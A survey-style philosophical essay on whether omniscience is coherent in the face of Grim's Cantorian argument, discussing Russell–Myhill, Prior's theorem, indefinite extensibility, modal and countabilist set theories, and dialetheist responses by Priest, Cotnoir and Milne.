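The paradox requires only the weaker conclusion that some classes share their propositions. But anyone who accepts only some sharing needs to explain which classes do.

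Sharing also does not answer Prior. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, observes that Prior's theorem looks false however finely we divide propositions. Even if the True and the False were the only things to record, the theorem would imply that the machine had recorded both.

The usual proof of the Russell–Myhill paradox shows that the structured view of propositions fails in some case, but doesn't identify the case. So we might keep most of the view by claiming only that propositions are structured whenever we can express them with a complete sentence. Fritz, Lederman and Uzquiano (2021) prove in *Closed Structure* that this restricted claim is consistent in standard higher-order logic. But it becomes inconsistent if we add ways of speaking about propositions in the plural, such as "these propositions". We can then describe a specific counterexample by adapting a proof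 of Cantor's theorem that defines two sets with the same partner.

They argue that anyone who accepts the original language should accept the plural phrases too, so they reject the restricted claim. They leave open a similar claim about when we can swap one sentence for another in reports of what people believe, which is a different question from when two propositions are the same. For example, someone may believe that Hesperus is Hesperus but not that Hesperus is Phosphorus, although both names refer to Venus.

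Bacon (2022), in *A Theory of Structured Propositions*, treats propositions as structured, but like pictures instead of sentences. The proposition that Alice loves Bob is like a diagram with places for Alice and Bob. Removing Alice leaves a diagram with a hole, which represents the property of loving Bob, and filling the hole with Carol gives the proposition that Carol loves Bob. Bacon argues that the usual logical notation assumes too much about which properties can be built in this way. The two assumptions behind the Russell–Myhill paradox fit propositions modelled on sentences, and the principles that the paradox refutes are false on his theory.

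This may save structure as a theory of what the world is like, but Bacon does not offer it as a theory of belief. The number 98 + 19 is 117, and it does not have 98 and 19 as parts. So the structure of reality does not explain how someone who is bad at arithmetic can believe that 117 = 117 but not that 117 = 98 + 19. Bacon suggests explaining this by the structure of the ways we represent numbers. To assess omniscience, we need to know what the objects of knowledge are, so his theory does not settle whether each collection of truths gives an omniscient being something different to know.

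### Sorting propositions into levels

In 1908 Russell published his own solution, the ramified theory of types, which sorts propositions into levels. Propositions of level 0 are not about propositions. Those of level 1 can be about all propositions of level 0, those of level 2 about all propositions of level 1, and so on. No proposition can be about all the propositions of its own level.

So *r*, which is about the propositions in *w*, is at a higher level than all of them, and the question of whether it is one of them does not arise. Similarly, the machine can record only that everything *of a particular level* that it records at noon is false. If it records this about level 0, the record is of level 1 and so is not about itself. If it records nothing else at noon, the record is true, because the machine has recorded nothing of level 0.

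The levels can seem like an arbitrary device for avoiding paradox, and they make it impossible to state omniscience in a single sentence. We can say that God knows every truth of level 0 and that God knows every truth of level 1, but not that God knows every truth of every level. Menzel makes a similar complaint about type theories in general. Their defenders want to say that every property belongs to some type, but this seems to be a claim about all properties, whatever their type.

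Dividing propositions into levels also requires restricting a rule of logic, universal instantiation. If the rule held without limit for both "every proposition of level 0" and "every proposition of level 1", a claim about every proposition of level 0 would imply the same claim about any proposition of level 1, and vice versa. The two phrases would then be equivalent, and the division into levels would be pointless.

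In *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead added an axiom of reducibility to recover ordinary mathematics. Roughly, the axiom guarantees that any higher-level condition has a counterpart of the lowest possible level that applies to exactly the same things. A proof published in 2023 shows that the core of the structured view is inconsistent in the ramified theory with reducibility, although philosophers had thought the axiom was compatible with Russell's solution to paradoxes about propositions. The axiom does not bring back Prior's paradox, so levels are a better answer to it than to Russell and Myhill's.

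### Restricting universal instantiation

Bacon and colleagues explore whether we can restrict universal instantiation without dividing propositions into levels. They compare Prior's problem with the problem of names that refer to nothing. Alice can say that Pegasus flies, although Pegasus does not exist, and so there is nothing of which she said that it flies. In the same way, the machine could record that everything it records at noon is false, although there is nothing that it records at noon. We then cannot apply "everything the machine records at noon is false" to L, so the proof fails.

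This means giving up some natural inferences. If I am thinking that snow is white, it would no longer follow that there is something I am thinking. It would also weaken the definition of omniscience. Suppose that for every *p*, if *p*, then God knows that *p*. Without universal instantiation, it does not follow that if snow is white, God knows that snow is white. This conclusion would require the further premise that "snow is white" expresses something that "every" covers.

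Williamson objects that such a restriction would affect sciences that have nothing to do with thought or language. A physicist who applies a general law often needs an instance of it. Each time, the explanation would require an extra premise that is strange to assume in physics, for example that universal instantiation fails only for matters involving thought and that the phenomenon does not involve thought.

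Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano are themselves pessimistic about restricting the rule, and incline to accept Prior's theorem. Williamson agrees that it is better to look for the complication in words such as "write" and "think". Each may stand for many subtly different relations, and what someone writes may depend on facts that are not obvious to the writer or to anyone watching. He admits that this is a direction for research and not yet an explanation. When he writes a sentence like L on a page, the theorem still seems to make a false prediction about something we can see.

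### Building propositions in stages

In *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, Kment defends structured propositions by asking what makes things exist. He assumes that a set exists partly because each of its members does, that a proposition exists partly because each thing it is about does, and that nothing exists even partly because of itself.

It follows that no set contains a proposition about that set. If a set *s* contained the proposition that *s* is identical to itself, then *s* would exist partly because the proposition does, and the proposition would exist partly because *s* does. So *s* would exist partly because of itself. The diagonal set would contain the self-identity proposition of every set that does not contain its own. Since no set contains its own, the diagonal set would have to contain the self-identity proposition of every set, including itself, which is impossible. So the diagonal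 set does not exist, and this reason for denying its existence does not depend on the paradox.

On Kment's picture, sets and propositions come in levels, with no highest level, and each level contains new ones that depend on the levels below. For any level, there is a set of the diagonal propositions below it. The proposition about this set comes later, so it is not in the set, and no contradiction follows. But there is no set, plurality or conjunction of all propositions.

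Unlike Russell's levels, these do not restrict what a sentence can be about, so we can still say that God knows every truth. Kment's approach treats Russell's paradox about sets in the same way. The reply that classes can share a proposition has no counterpart for that paradox, because the counterpart would mean that two different sets are the same set.

The approach has two weak points. To extend it to pluralities, Kment has to assume that a plurality exists in addition to the things in it, which Boolos denied. It also does not cover the version of the paradox that uses properties. Socrates has the property of being human, for example, but his existence does not explain why the property exists. Kment leaves this version for future work.

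Menzel also thinks that propositions are built in stages, but he rejects types. In his logic, properties and propositions are objects like any others, and one kind of variable covers them all. He argues that this fits ordinary language better, since "Chelsea loves loving" seems to be about a single relation of loving, not a series of relations of different types.

In Menzel's logic, Prior's proof needs an extra principle: the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence. Menzel concludes that Prior's theorem is a paradox about truth rather than pure logic, but does not claim to solve it. He answers the set-theoretic version of the Russell–Myhill paradox by denying that the diagonal set exists, which standard set theory allows him to do.

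The plural version is harder for him, because plural comprehension looks like a law of logic. He suggests that a proposition can be about certain things only if all of them are available at some earlier stage. Every stage has new propositions that are not among the things they are about, so there is no stage at which all such propositions are available. On this suggestion, they exist, but no proposition, and so no truth, is about all of them together.

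Grim had argued that this violates our basic concept of truth. Menzel gives a reason for it by comparing propositions with sets. Many sets do not belong to themselves, but no set contains them all. The comparison is less convincing because we seem able to state truths about the propositions in question, for instance that there are many of them. Menzel would have to explain what someone who says this has expressed.

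### Grim's premise

If the collections in Grim's premise are sets, the Russell–Myhill paradox does not threaten it. We can accept that each set of truths has its own truth and conclude, as Grim did, that no set contains all truths.

If they are pluralities or properties, we have to give up either the premise or comprehension, whether or not anyone is omniscient. Kment would deny that every condition on truths picks out a plurality, while Menzel and the defenders of coarse-grained propositions would deny the premise.

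Grim is right that the premise is attractive, especially to anyone who thinks that propositions about different things are themselves different. *Aboutness Paradox* (2021) takes the Russell–Myhill paradox to depend on this kind of link between what propositions are about and when they are the same. But if we give up either the premise or comprehension, we can still say that a being knows each truth. Only Russell's levels prevent us from saying this in a single sentence, and they also prevent Grim from denying it in one.

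## Does truth outrun every totality?

Kment's levels of propositions have no top, so no level contains every proposition. Philosophers of mathematics had already described sets in this way, and the British philosopher Michael Dummett called concepts with this feature indefinitely extensible. A concept is indefinitely extensible if any definite totality of things that fall under it yields another thing that falls under it but is outside that totality. If truth is such a concept, Grim's argument may show only that the truths never form a finished domain, and omniscience may still be possible.

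### Russell and the ordinals

The standard example is the concept of an ordinal. The ordinals start with the finite ones, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and continue with the first infinite one, ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. For any set of ordinals, there is an ordinal greater than all its members.

| Set of ordinals | First ordinal beyond it |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 3 |
| all the finite ordinals | ω |
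| all the finite ordinals, and ω | ω + 1 |

Cantor recognised that a set of all ordinals would therefore be contradictory. In his 1905 paper *On Some Difficulties in the Theory of Transfinite Numbers and Order Types*, Russell found a general pattern behind this contradiction. It requires a property and an operation that takes any class of things with the property and produces another thing that has the property but is not in the class. If there were a class of everything with the property, the operation would produce something that both had the property and lacked it.

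Russell called such classes "self-reproductive". He saw two ways to avoid the contradiction. Either there is no class of everything with the property, or there is such a class but the operation produces nothing when applied to it.

Truth seems to fit this pattern, because every set of truths has a diagonal truth outside it. In the earlier example, *a* is the truth that snow is white, and *b* is the truth that all members of {*a*} are true. The diagonal truth for {*a*, *b*} is *c*, that all members of {*b*} are true. The diagonal truth for {*a*, *b*, *c*} is *d*, that all members of {*b*, *c*} are true. The series continues in the same way.

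This works only if different sets have different truths about them. On the coarse-grained view, *b*, *c* and *d* are all the same truth as *a*, so they don't form a series of distinct truths.

### What is a definite totality?

Dummett thought that classical logic fails for claims about everything that falls under an indefinitely extensible concept, so that we could not assume, for example, that every such claim is either true or not true. This brings him close to intuitionism, the philosophy founded by L. E. J. Brouwer on which mathematics is a construction of the mind. In *On distance and proximity between Dummett and Brouwer*, van Atten (2026) argues that Dummett's position on indefinite extensibility is closer to Brouwer's than Dummett's own account suggests.

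Giving up the law of excluded middle does not by itself remove the contradictions. If a set belongs to itself exactly when it does not, a contradiction follows even without assuming that it either does or does not. Dummett therefore still has to deny that there is a definite totality of all sets.

Alex Oliver thinks the main difficulty is that Dummett never explained the phrase "definite totality" (abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'indefinite extensibility'*). If the phrase just means "set", calling truth indefinitely extensible only repeats Grim's conclusion that no set contains all truths. If it means more, we need to know what else a collection must have to be definite.

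Philosophers also disagree about what follows from indefinite extensibility. Clark (1998), in *Dummett's Argument for the Indefinite Extensibility of Set and Real Number*, agrees that the sets form an indefinitely extensible domain, but questions whether this raises any issue about which sets there are. Wright (2018), in *How high the sky?*, defends Dummett's argument as a powerful reason to think that the concept of a set is indeterminate. The disagreement matters for omniscience because a defender can say that a being knows every truth if it is settled which truths there are. If that is not settled, there may be no fact about whether any being knows them all.

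### Luna's reply to Grim

In *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, the philosopher Laureano Luna Cabañero (2012) argues that the set-based version of Grim's argument depends in several ways on mathematical Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of our thought. He sketches an alternative based on indefinite extensibility, in which Grim's argument could be inconclusive. However, Lembke quotes him as writing that the argument "is still living".

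Platonism might matter because, if all truths already exist, there seems to be a complete collection of them for a being to know, and Grim can ask about the truths that meet the diagonal condition. But if a truth about a collection becomes available only after the collection does, no collection of truths is ever complete. The diagonal truth is then the next to become available, and its absence from the collection does not show that the being has missed anything.

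Many theists cannot easily accept this picture, because they think God has always known every truth, including every truth about infinite collections. They might answer that "after" does not refer to time. A set, for example, depends on its members but does not come into existence later than they do. But then they need to explain why God cannot consider the whole series at once.

Grim also argued that we cannot even define omniscience, because the definition quantifies over all truths. Luna suggests that we can define an omniscient being without quantifying over a collection too large to be a set. For example, we could call a being omniscient if, for any definite domain of truths, it knows every truth in that domain. But "any definite domain" seems to quantify over all domains, so the same problem may arise for the collection of domains.

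### Possible truths

A more precise account uses the logic of possibility and necessity. In *Varieties of Indefinite Extensibility*, Uzquiano (2015) first considers the claim that, given any sets, there is a further set not among them. This contradicts plural comprehension, which implies that there are some things that are all and only the sets. The contradiction disappears if the claim is only that there *could* be a further set.

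"Could" here refers to an imagined process in which sets form in stages, each set after its members. Something is possible at a stage if it holds at that stage or a later one, and necessary if it holds at that stage and every later one. This differs from the sense in which it could have rained, which concerns how things might have gone differently. Linnebo's *The potential hierarchy of sets* (2013) develops a modal set theory on this basis. The theory and ZF can each be translated into the other, so mathematicians can keep all their usual results.

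Applied to truths, the idea is that any truths can be collected, and there can then be a truth that is not among them. At every stage, there are some truths that together are all the truths at that stage. This removes an awkward consequence of restricting plural comprehension, that there are no such things as the truths God knows. At each stage there are such things, and they may be all the truths at that stage. We do have to give up the claim that some stage contains all the truths of every stage.

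Studd (2017) describes the dispute over such views as largely a trade-off between generality and collectability. People who think that any things can form a set have to accept that every domain leaves something out, so those who think we can speak of absolutely everything have to accept that some things do not form a set.

### Two kinds of complete knower

On the modal account, "it could know every truth" has two meanings. Let T(*x*) mean that *x* is a truth, K(*x*) that the being knows *x*, and *x* ≺ *xx* that *x* is one of the things *xx*. The symbol ◇ means "at this stage or some later one", and □ means "at this stage and every later one".

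The piecemeal reading is that for any truths there could be, the being could know them:

□∀*xx*(∀*x*(*x* ≺ *xx* → T(*x*)) → ◇∀*x*(*x* ≺ *xx* → K(*x*))).

The all-at-once reading is that the being could know all the truths there could be:

◇∃*xx*(□∀*x*(T(*x*) → *x* ≺ *xx*) ∧ ∀*x*(*x* ≺ *xx* → K(*x*))).

In other words, at some stage the being knows all the truths of that stage, and no later stage adds any new ones.

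The piecemeal reading does not imply the all-at-once reading. For any whole number, someone could write down a larger one, but nobody could write down a whole number larger than all the others. Similarly, the being may be able to learn any truths we choose even though there is no stage at which it has learned every truth.

For example, suppose that each stage adds just one truth, starting with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A late knower learns each truth at the next stage, while a prompt knower learns it immediately.

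| Stage | Truths | The late knower knows | The prompt knower knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b* | nothing | *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* |

If the stages continue without end, both knowers satisfy the piecemeal reading, because by the next stage both know any truths that exist at the current one. Neither satisfies the all-at-once reading, because every stage lacks the truth that the next one adds. If there could always be a further truth, no knower, however powerful, could satisfy the all-at-once reading.

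The late knower also shows how weak the piecemeal reading is. At every stage, there is something that this knower does not know. The prompt knower meets a stronger condition:

□∀*x*(T(*x*) → K(*x*)).

At every stage, this being knows every truth there is. This condition is consistent with the modal account because replacing K with T makes it trivial, as with omniscience stated by quantifying into sentence position. So if truth is indefinitely extensible in this sense, Grim's argument does not rule out such a being.

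### Do truths come in stages?

The modal account needs a reason to think that truths come in stages. Stephen Yablo offered one for sets, arguing that it can be settled whether each thing is a set without it being settled which things there are, because new sets can always form. Hall, in *Indefinite Extensibility and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, doubts that this carries over easily to truths. When we speak about truths in general, we seem to mean whatever is the case, and no obvious process adds to that.

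Hall discusses Peter van Inwagen's argument about the principle that every contingent truth has a sufficient reason. Suppose that there is a conjunction of all contingent truths, and that some truth explains it. If the explanation is contingent, it is part of the conjunction and so explains itself. If it is necessary, the conjunction is necessary too. Samuel Levey replied that contingent truth is indefinitely extensible, so there is no totality of contingent truths. Hall answers that merely denying that there is such a totality explains nothing. He then restates the principle in modal terms, as the claim that every contingent truth could be explained at some later stage, and argues that with plausible further assumptions it still follows that every truth is necessary.

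A modal restatement therefore does not defeat every such argument. Hall's result depends on principles about explanation, and nothing in the definition of omniscience plays the same role. But his doubt about stages applies directly to Grim's case. Answering Grim in this way requires a theory like Kment's, on which a truth about a collection depends on that collection.

### Can anyone state the thesis?

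Timothy Williamson and others have objected to the thesis that every domain leaves something out. They argue that nobody can state it without the absolute generality it denies. If the thesis covers absolutely all domains, then we can speak of everything after all. If it covers only some, one of the others may contain everything. Plantinga raised a similar objection against Grim.

The modal version provides an answer by using □ to generalise about how the stages can continue, without referring to a domain of all domains. Studd thinks we should set aside the older worries about whether such arguments are coherent. However, □ and ∀ together function much like an absolutely general "every", since □∀*x* covers whatever there is at any later stage. A critic can say that the modal version keeps absolute generality and changes only the notation.

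The critic is right about generality, but on the modal account we can make a claim about the truths of every stage even though no stage has a plurality that includes them all.

Williamson suggested in 1998 that the meanings of our words change. Uzquiano quotes his proposal that for any reasonable meaning of "set" there is a more inclusive one, which we can adopt "while feeling that we are going on in the same way". The contradiction arises only when we try to combine all these meanings into one. In Uzquiano's version, the domain of all objects stays the same, and only which objects we call "sets" changes.

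If the word "truth" works this way, the limit may lie in our language rather than in what a being can know. A being could know more than "truth" covers under any one meaning. This is promising for theists, but it makes omniscience hard to describe, because whenever we say that God knows every truth, we could claim more by using the next meaning of the word.

According to his PhilArchive abstract, Graham Priest also finds indefinite extensibility hard to formulate coherently, but thinks the notion makes good sense if some contradictions are true.

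### Countabilism

A further proposal applies the idea of stages to Cantor's theorem. A collection is countable if we can pair each of its members with a different whole number. Cantor's theorem implies that a set of all sets of whole numbers would not be countable. Countabilists hold that every infinite collection is countable, so they deny that such a set exists.

Countabilists accept Cantor's reasoning. Suppose certain sets of whole numbers exist at some stage. At a later stage, they say, there could be a pairing that gives each of those sets its own whole number. Cantor's proof then uses this pairing to define a set that it leaves out, but this set did not exist at the earlier stage. So no stage contains all the sets of whole numbers, and the whole numbers have no power set.

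Grim's original argument would then fail where he says that the set of truths has more subsets than members. The argument with R would survive because it does not need power sets. There would therefore still be no set of all truths, but for a different reason. The usual reason is that there are too many truths to form a set, whereas on the countabilist view there are never more truths than whole numbers, but there could always be another.

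A serious drawback of countabilism is that it conflicts with how mathematicians ordinarily treat the real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, as a single uncountable set. Countabilists have to reinterpret this practice, for instance as being about the numbers available at a stage. Chris Scambler developed a modal set theory that makes the position workable, without concluding that every set is countable. Luna and W. Taylor also studied a universe of definable sets in which indefinite extensibility leaves every set countable.

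Barton (2025), in *Is (Un)Countabilism Restrictive?*, argues that, on a formal notion of restrictiveness, belief in uncountable sets is the restrictive view. This answers the complaint that countabilists simply forbid large sets, but a theory can be less restrictive than its rivals and still be false.

### Is growing knowledge omniscience?

A system can keep learning forever without ever learning every truth, even where the truths are fixed. Grim discusses "ideal learners", systems that add and withdraw axioms by trial and error. The logician R. G. Jeroslow showed that some learners of this kind cannot arrive at every truth of the form "every whole number passes this test", even when a mechanical procedure can check each number. His result covers learners that are consistent, eventually settle on what to accept, and accept whatever follows from it. It may not apply to God, who need not be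 such a learner.

The late knower should not count as omniscient either, since at every stage there is a truth it lacks. The prompt knower has a much better claim to omniscience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as "maximal or complete knowledge". The prompt knower's knowledge is complete at every stage, because it includes every truth that exists at that stage. But it is never maximal, because there could always be more to know.

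The reason someone believes in omniscience determines which of these matters. A theist who thinks that nothing escapes God's notice may need only complete knowledge at every stage. That is not enough for one who follows Anselm in inferring omniscience from God's greatness. Einar Duenger Bohn argued in 2012 that greatness is itself indefinitely extensible, so that for any possible great being, there could be a greater one. If greater knowledge makes a being greater, the prompt knower is less great at any stage than at the next.

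## Could the contradiction simply be true?

The philosopher Graham Priest rejects both of Russell's ways of avoiding the contradiction about the ordinals and accepts the contradiction. He would likewise say that there is a totality of all truths, and that it both leaves out and contains the same truth.

### Dialetheism and explosion

Priest defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998), he and Richard Routley coined the word in 1981. A standard example is the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which dialetheists take to be both true and false. They do not think every contradiction is true, a view that would make every statement true.

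In classical logic, however, a single true contradiction does make every statement true. Logicians call this explosion. Suppose that snow is white and also not white:

1. Snow is white.
2. So either snow is white or the Moon is made of cheese.
3. Snow is not white.
4. So the Moon is made of cheese.

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction does not imply everything. The step to line 4 is invalid in Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP. A statement in LP has the value 1 if it is only true, 0 if only false, and ½ if both. The negation of a statement with value *v* has the value 1 − *v*, and "A or B" takes the higher of the two values. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least ½ whenever all its premises are. If "snow is white" has the value ½ and the claim about the Moon has the value 0, then lines 1, 2 and 3 all have the value ½, but line 4 has the value 0.

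Someone can use such a logic without accepting dialetheism. A programmer might want one for a database with conflicting entries, without thinking that both entries are true.

### The inclosure schema

Priest developed Russell's 1905 pattern into what he calls the inclosure schema. Priest (2010), in *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference*, states it using two conditions, φ and θ, and an operation δ:

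- **Existence:** there is a set Ω of all the things that are φ, and Ω meets condition θ.
- **Transcendence:** if *X* is a subset of Ω that meets θ, then δ(*X*) is not a member of *X*.
- **Closure:** for any such *X*, δ(*X*) is a member of Ω.

The condition θ picks out the subsets to which δ applies. Since Ω is a subset of itself and meets θ, we can apply δ to Ω. By transcendence δ(Ω) is not in Ω, and by closure it is:

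δ(Ω) ∉ Ω ∧ δ(Ω) ∈ Ω.

In the two examples below, δ applies to every subset, so we can ignore θ. For truths, let D(*X*) be the set of members of *X* that are not in the collections they are about.

| | Sets | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | the set of all sets | the set of all truths |
| δ(*X*) | the set of those members of *X* that do not belong to themselves | the truth that everything in D(*X*) is true |
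| Why δ(*X*) is outside *X* | if it were in *X*, it would belong to itself exactly when it did not | if it were in *X*, it would belong to D(*X*) exactly when it did not |
| Why δ(*X*) is in Ω | it is a set | everything in D(*X*) is true |
| δ(Ω) | Russell's set, which is and is not in the set of all sets | a truth that is and is not in the set of all truths |

If *X* contains only some of the truths, δ(*X*) is a truth outside it. The contradiction appears only when *X* contains every truth.

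Priest argues in *Beyond the Limits of Thought* that the limits of thought are contradictory because they are "boundaries which cannot be crossed, but yet which are crossed" (quoted in Weber 2019, *At the Limits of Thought*). He agrees with Dummett that concepts such as "ordinal" are indefinitely extensible, but holds that there is still a determinate totality of ordinals, which has contradictory properties.

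### A being that is and is not omniscient

Suppose a being knows exactly the members of Ω, the set of all truths. It knows δ(Ω), because δ(Ω) is in Ω, and it also does not know δ(Ω), because δ(Ω) is not in Ω. So the being knows every truth, and there is a truth it does not know.

Cotnoir (2017), in *Theism and Dialethism*, works out this answer to Grim using naïve set theory, in which every condition defines a set. The theory therefore has a set of everything, as New Foundations does, but it also has Russell's set and a set of all truths. Because the background logic is LP, the contradiction about Russell's set does not imply every other statement.

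As in New Foundations, Cantor's theorem fails for the set of everything, and Cotnoir concludes that Grim's original argument fails with it. Zach Weber, another dialetheist, keeps the theorem. In an interview with Marshall in *Yes and No*, he said that for any set there is a bigger one, but that the set of all sets is as big as a set can be. On this view, that set is both bigger than itself and not bigger than itself.

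Cotnoir's version also leads to contradiction. In it, some truths are also untrue, so it is both true and false that there is a set of all truths. If omniscience requires such a set, then God is both omniscient and not omniscient, and the claim that an all-knowing and all-powerful being exists is also both true and false.

Cotnoir reports that nearly all the axioms of ZF, including the power set axiom, follow from the theory, but it is weaker than this suggests. In LP, "if A then B" means "not A or B", and we cannot infer B from this and A, for the same reason that we cannot reach line 4 about the Moon. The theory can therefore have ZF's axioms without having many of the theorems that follow from them in ZF. Logicians have developed naïve set theory with a stronger "if", and have shown that the resulting theory does not imply every statement.

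Cotnoir considers three ways to keep the contradiction out of God's nature:

- **Reject contraposition**, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A". If all swans were black and one swan were both black and not black, he sees no reason to infer that it was not a swan. Similarly, God could fail to know a truth without failing to be omniscient.
- **Leave omniscience undefined.** Contradictions about which truths God knows would then imply nothing about whether God is omniscient.
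- **Locate the contradictions in language.** Our best descriptions of God would be inconsistent, perhaps because of our own limits, but God would not be.

The first two proposals keep the word "omniscient" by weakening its connection with knowing every truth. The dispute with Grim was about that connection. The third proposal has more support in theology, where many writers have held that human language cannot describe God accurately.

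### Milne's argument

A shorter route to the same conclusion needs no sets. Milne (2007), in *Omniscient beings are dialetheists*, asks us to consider this sentence, S: "No omniscient being knows that which the sentence S expresses." He argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some omniscient being knows what S expresses. Nobody can know something that is not true, so S is true, and no omniscient being knows what S expresses.
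2. The supposition has led to its own denial. So no omniscient being knows what S expresses, which means that S is true.
3. If there is an omniscient being, it knows every truth, including what S expresses.
4. So an omniscient being both knows and does not know what S expresses. It also knows that this contradiction is true, so it is a dialetheist.

Dialetheists can accept step 2. Either some omniscient being knows what S expresses or none does, and in both cases none does.

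Someone who rejects true contradictions can read the argument as a proof that there are no omniscient beings. Milne points out that S would then be true, which makes S hard to dismiss as meaningless. A theist could answer, as Prior did about the machine's record, that S expresses nothing if there is an omniscient being. But then we would have to settle whether God exists before we could tell whether S expresses anything.

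A better reply is that omniscience is not the source of the problem, because ordinary reasoners face the same contradiction as God. Take "Nobody knows what this sentence expresses". If somebody knows it, it is true, so nobody knows it. Therefore nobody knows it, and it is true. But we have just proved it, and proving something is normally a way of coming to know it. "If omniscient beings are dialetheists, then so are anti-realists", a 2007 reply by Jesper Kallestrup listed on PhilArchive, draws a similar comparison with anti-realists, meaning here those who hold that no truth is beyond all possible knowledge.

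Claiming only that an omniscient being is possible does not keep the contradiction out of the actual world. In the version of LP with possibility that Cotnoir uses, "Possibly, A and not A" can never have a value above ½, so if it is true in the actual world, it is also false there. Someone who accepts this logic and Milne's argument, and who thinks an omniscient being is possible, must therefore accept an actual contradiction even if no omniscient being exists.

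### Believing no falsehood

An omniscient being is supposed to believe every truth and no falsehood. If "This sentence is false" is both true and false, the being must believe it, since it is true, and must not believe it, since it is false.

Cotnoir allows God to know some falsehoods, provided that they are also true, so knowledge still implies truth. This fits Grim's definition, on which the being believes something if and only if it is true, but gives up the separate ban on falsehoods. Priest could limit the ban to untrue statements, because he thinks that a statement can be false without being untrue. But he also accepts that "This sentence is not true" is both true and not true. A being that believes every truth would therefore believe that sentence, which is untrue.

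If we keep the ban, the being both believes and does not believe some things. *Should God believe the Liar?* (2021) derives this result and treats it as absurd. It also argues that dialetheism would destroy trust in God, because someone could reject a divine promise as false while admitting that it was true. One of its examples is the promise of safe pasture in the Psalms.

Dialetheists can reply that the contradictions concern only odd sentences and very large sets, not promises about land. Priest can't rely on this reply alone, because he holds that vague words also produce true contradictions, and "safe" is vague. A defender of God's reliability would need to explain which statements can be both true and false, as the paper requires.

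### Is there a contradiction about all truths?

Each condition of the schema relies on an assumption that somebody rejects. Existence requires a set of all truths, and Grim took the contradiction as proof that there is none. Priest supports this condition with the principle that whenever we speak about all things of some kind, there is a set-like domain of them. Cartwright rejected a similar principle, the All-in-One Principle. Transcendence requires different sets of truths to have different truths about them. On the coarse-grained view they need not, and δ(*X*) may already be in *X*. Closure requires that for each set of truths, there is a truth about it, which is harder to deny.

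Priest's statement of the schema requires only that the principles behind the conditions appear to be true, so fitting a case to the schema does not prove that the contradiction is real. *Diagonalizing by Fixed-Points* (2013) proves that if any inclosure exists, negation has a fixed point, a truth value that negation leaves unchanged. LP has such a value, since 1 − ½ = ½, but classical logic does not, because its negation swaps true and false. A classical logician can therefore conclude, in every case, that one of the conditions fails.

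Dialetheists also face a difficulty with the usual proof of transcendence, which assumes that δ(*X*) is in *X*, derives a contradiction, and infers that δ(*X*) is not in *X*. If some contradictions are true, deriving one no longer refutes the assumption. Priest therefore offers a weaker conclusion, that either δ(*X*) is not in *X* or some other contradiction is true. If closure is weakened in the same way, it follows that either δ(Ω) is both in Ω and not in Ω, or some other contradiction is true.

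Weber objects that this is a different claim, because the contradiction may have nothing to do with the limit. For example, the set of all members of some ordinary set that do not belong to themselves may both belong to itself and not belong to itself. Weber concludes that true contradictions are better understood as local, and that some limits cannot be contradictory because absurdity would follow. If he is right, accepting true contradictions does not by itself show that the totality of truths is contradictory, and a dialetheist has less reason to think that omniscience is contradictory.

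### Do the paradoxes share one structure?

Priest also argues that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same kind of solution. The usual treatments answer Russell's paradox by denying that a set exists, but often answer the liar by denying that the sentence is true or false. Priest claims that both paradoxes are inclosures. For the liar, Ω is the set of true sentences, δ applies to any subset that has a name, and δ(*X*) is the sentence "This sentence is not in *X*". When *X* is the set of all true sentences, δ(*X*) amounts to "This sentence is not true".

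Critics doubt that the schema identifies a single kind of paradox. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* (2013) argues that the schema covers some arguments that are not paradoxes of self-reference and leaves out some that are. In *Russell's Schema, Not Priest's Inclosure* (2009), Landini denies that the schema is the theorem Russell used and questions its application to paradoxes about definability.

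Priest has extended the schema to vagueness. In a series of colours that changes gradually from red to blue, let δ(*X*) be the first colour not in *X*. Applied to the set of red colours, the schema implies that the first colour that is not red is also red. But Oms and Zardini (2021), in *Inclosure and Intolerance*, argue that if Priest's solution to this paradox is correct, his argument that the paradox fits the schema is unsound.

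Curry's paradox is the hardest case for a uniform solution. *Should God believe the Liar?* gives a theological version: "If God believes this sentence, then God is Brazilian." Call this sentence C, and assume that God believes all truths and only truths.

1. Suppose that God believes C. Then C is true, so if God believes C, God is Brazilian. Since God does believe C, God is Brazilian.
2. We have shown that if God believes C, God is Brazilian. That is what C says, so C is true.
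3. So God believes C, and God is Brazilian.

Any other statement could replace "God is Brazilian" in Curry's paradox. The argument never uses negation, so accepting some contradictions does not help. Dialetheists usually restrict the rules for "if" instead, by rejecting contraction, the step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". Priest says that Curry's paradox has nothing to do with the limits of thought. But it looks very much like the liar, and if two such similar paradoxes can need different solutions, so can the liar and Russell's paradox.

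Dialetheism treats the paradoxes about sets and propositions alike, but so does Kment, who denies that the problematic collections exist. Uniformity therefore does not favour dialetheism over Kment's view.

### Reasoning without classical logic

Giving up explosion also means giving up some everyday inferences. If my keys are in the drawer or in my pocket, and they are not in the drawer, I conclude they are in my pocket. This inference is not valid in LP. Priest lets us use it by default until we meet a contradiction, which is enough for ordinary cases like this one. But Weber thinks we cannot presume consistency when we reason about paradoxical objects, and arguments about all truths involve such objects.

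Dialetheists also disagree about how far the revision goes. Fjellstad (2024), in *Dialetheism and the countermodel problem*, calls those who allow a consistent theory about their contradictory theory moderate dialetheists. Weber instead uses a paraconsistent logic at every level.

Allowing true contradictions creates a particular problem in arguments about God, because a critic who proves that God is not omniscient has not refuted a dialetheic theist, who may agree and add that God is omniscient too. Cotnoir shows that this position need not lead to accepting every claim, but does not recommend believing it.

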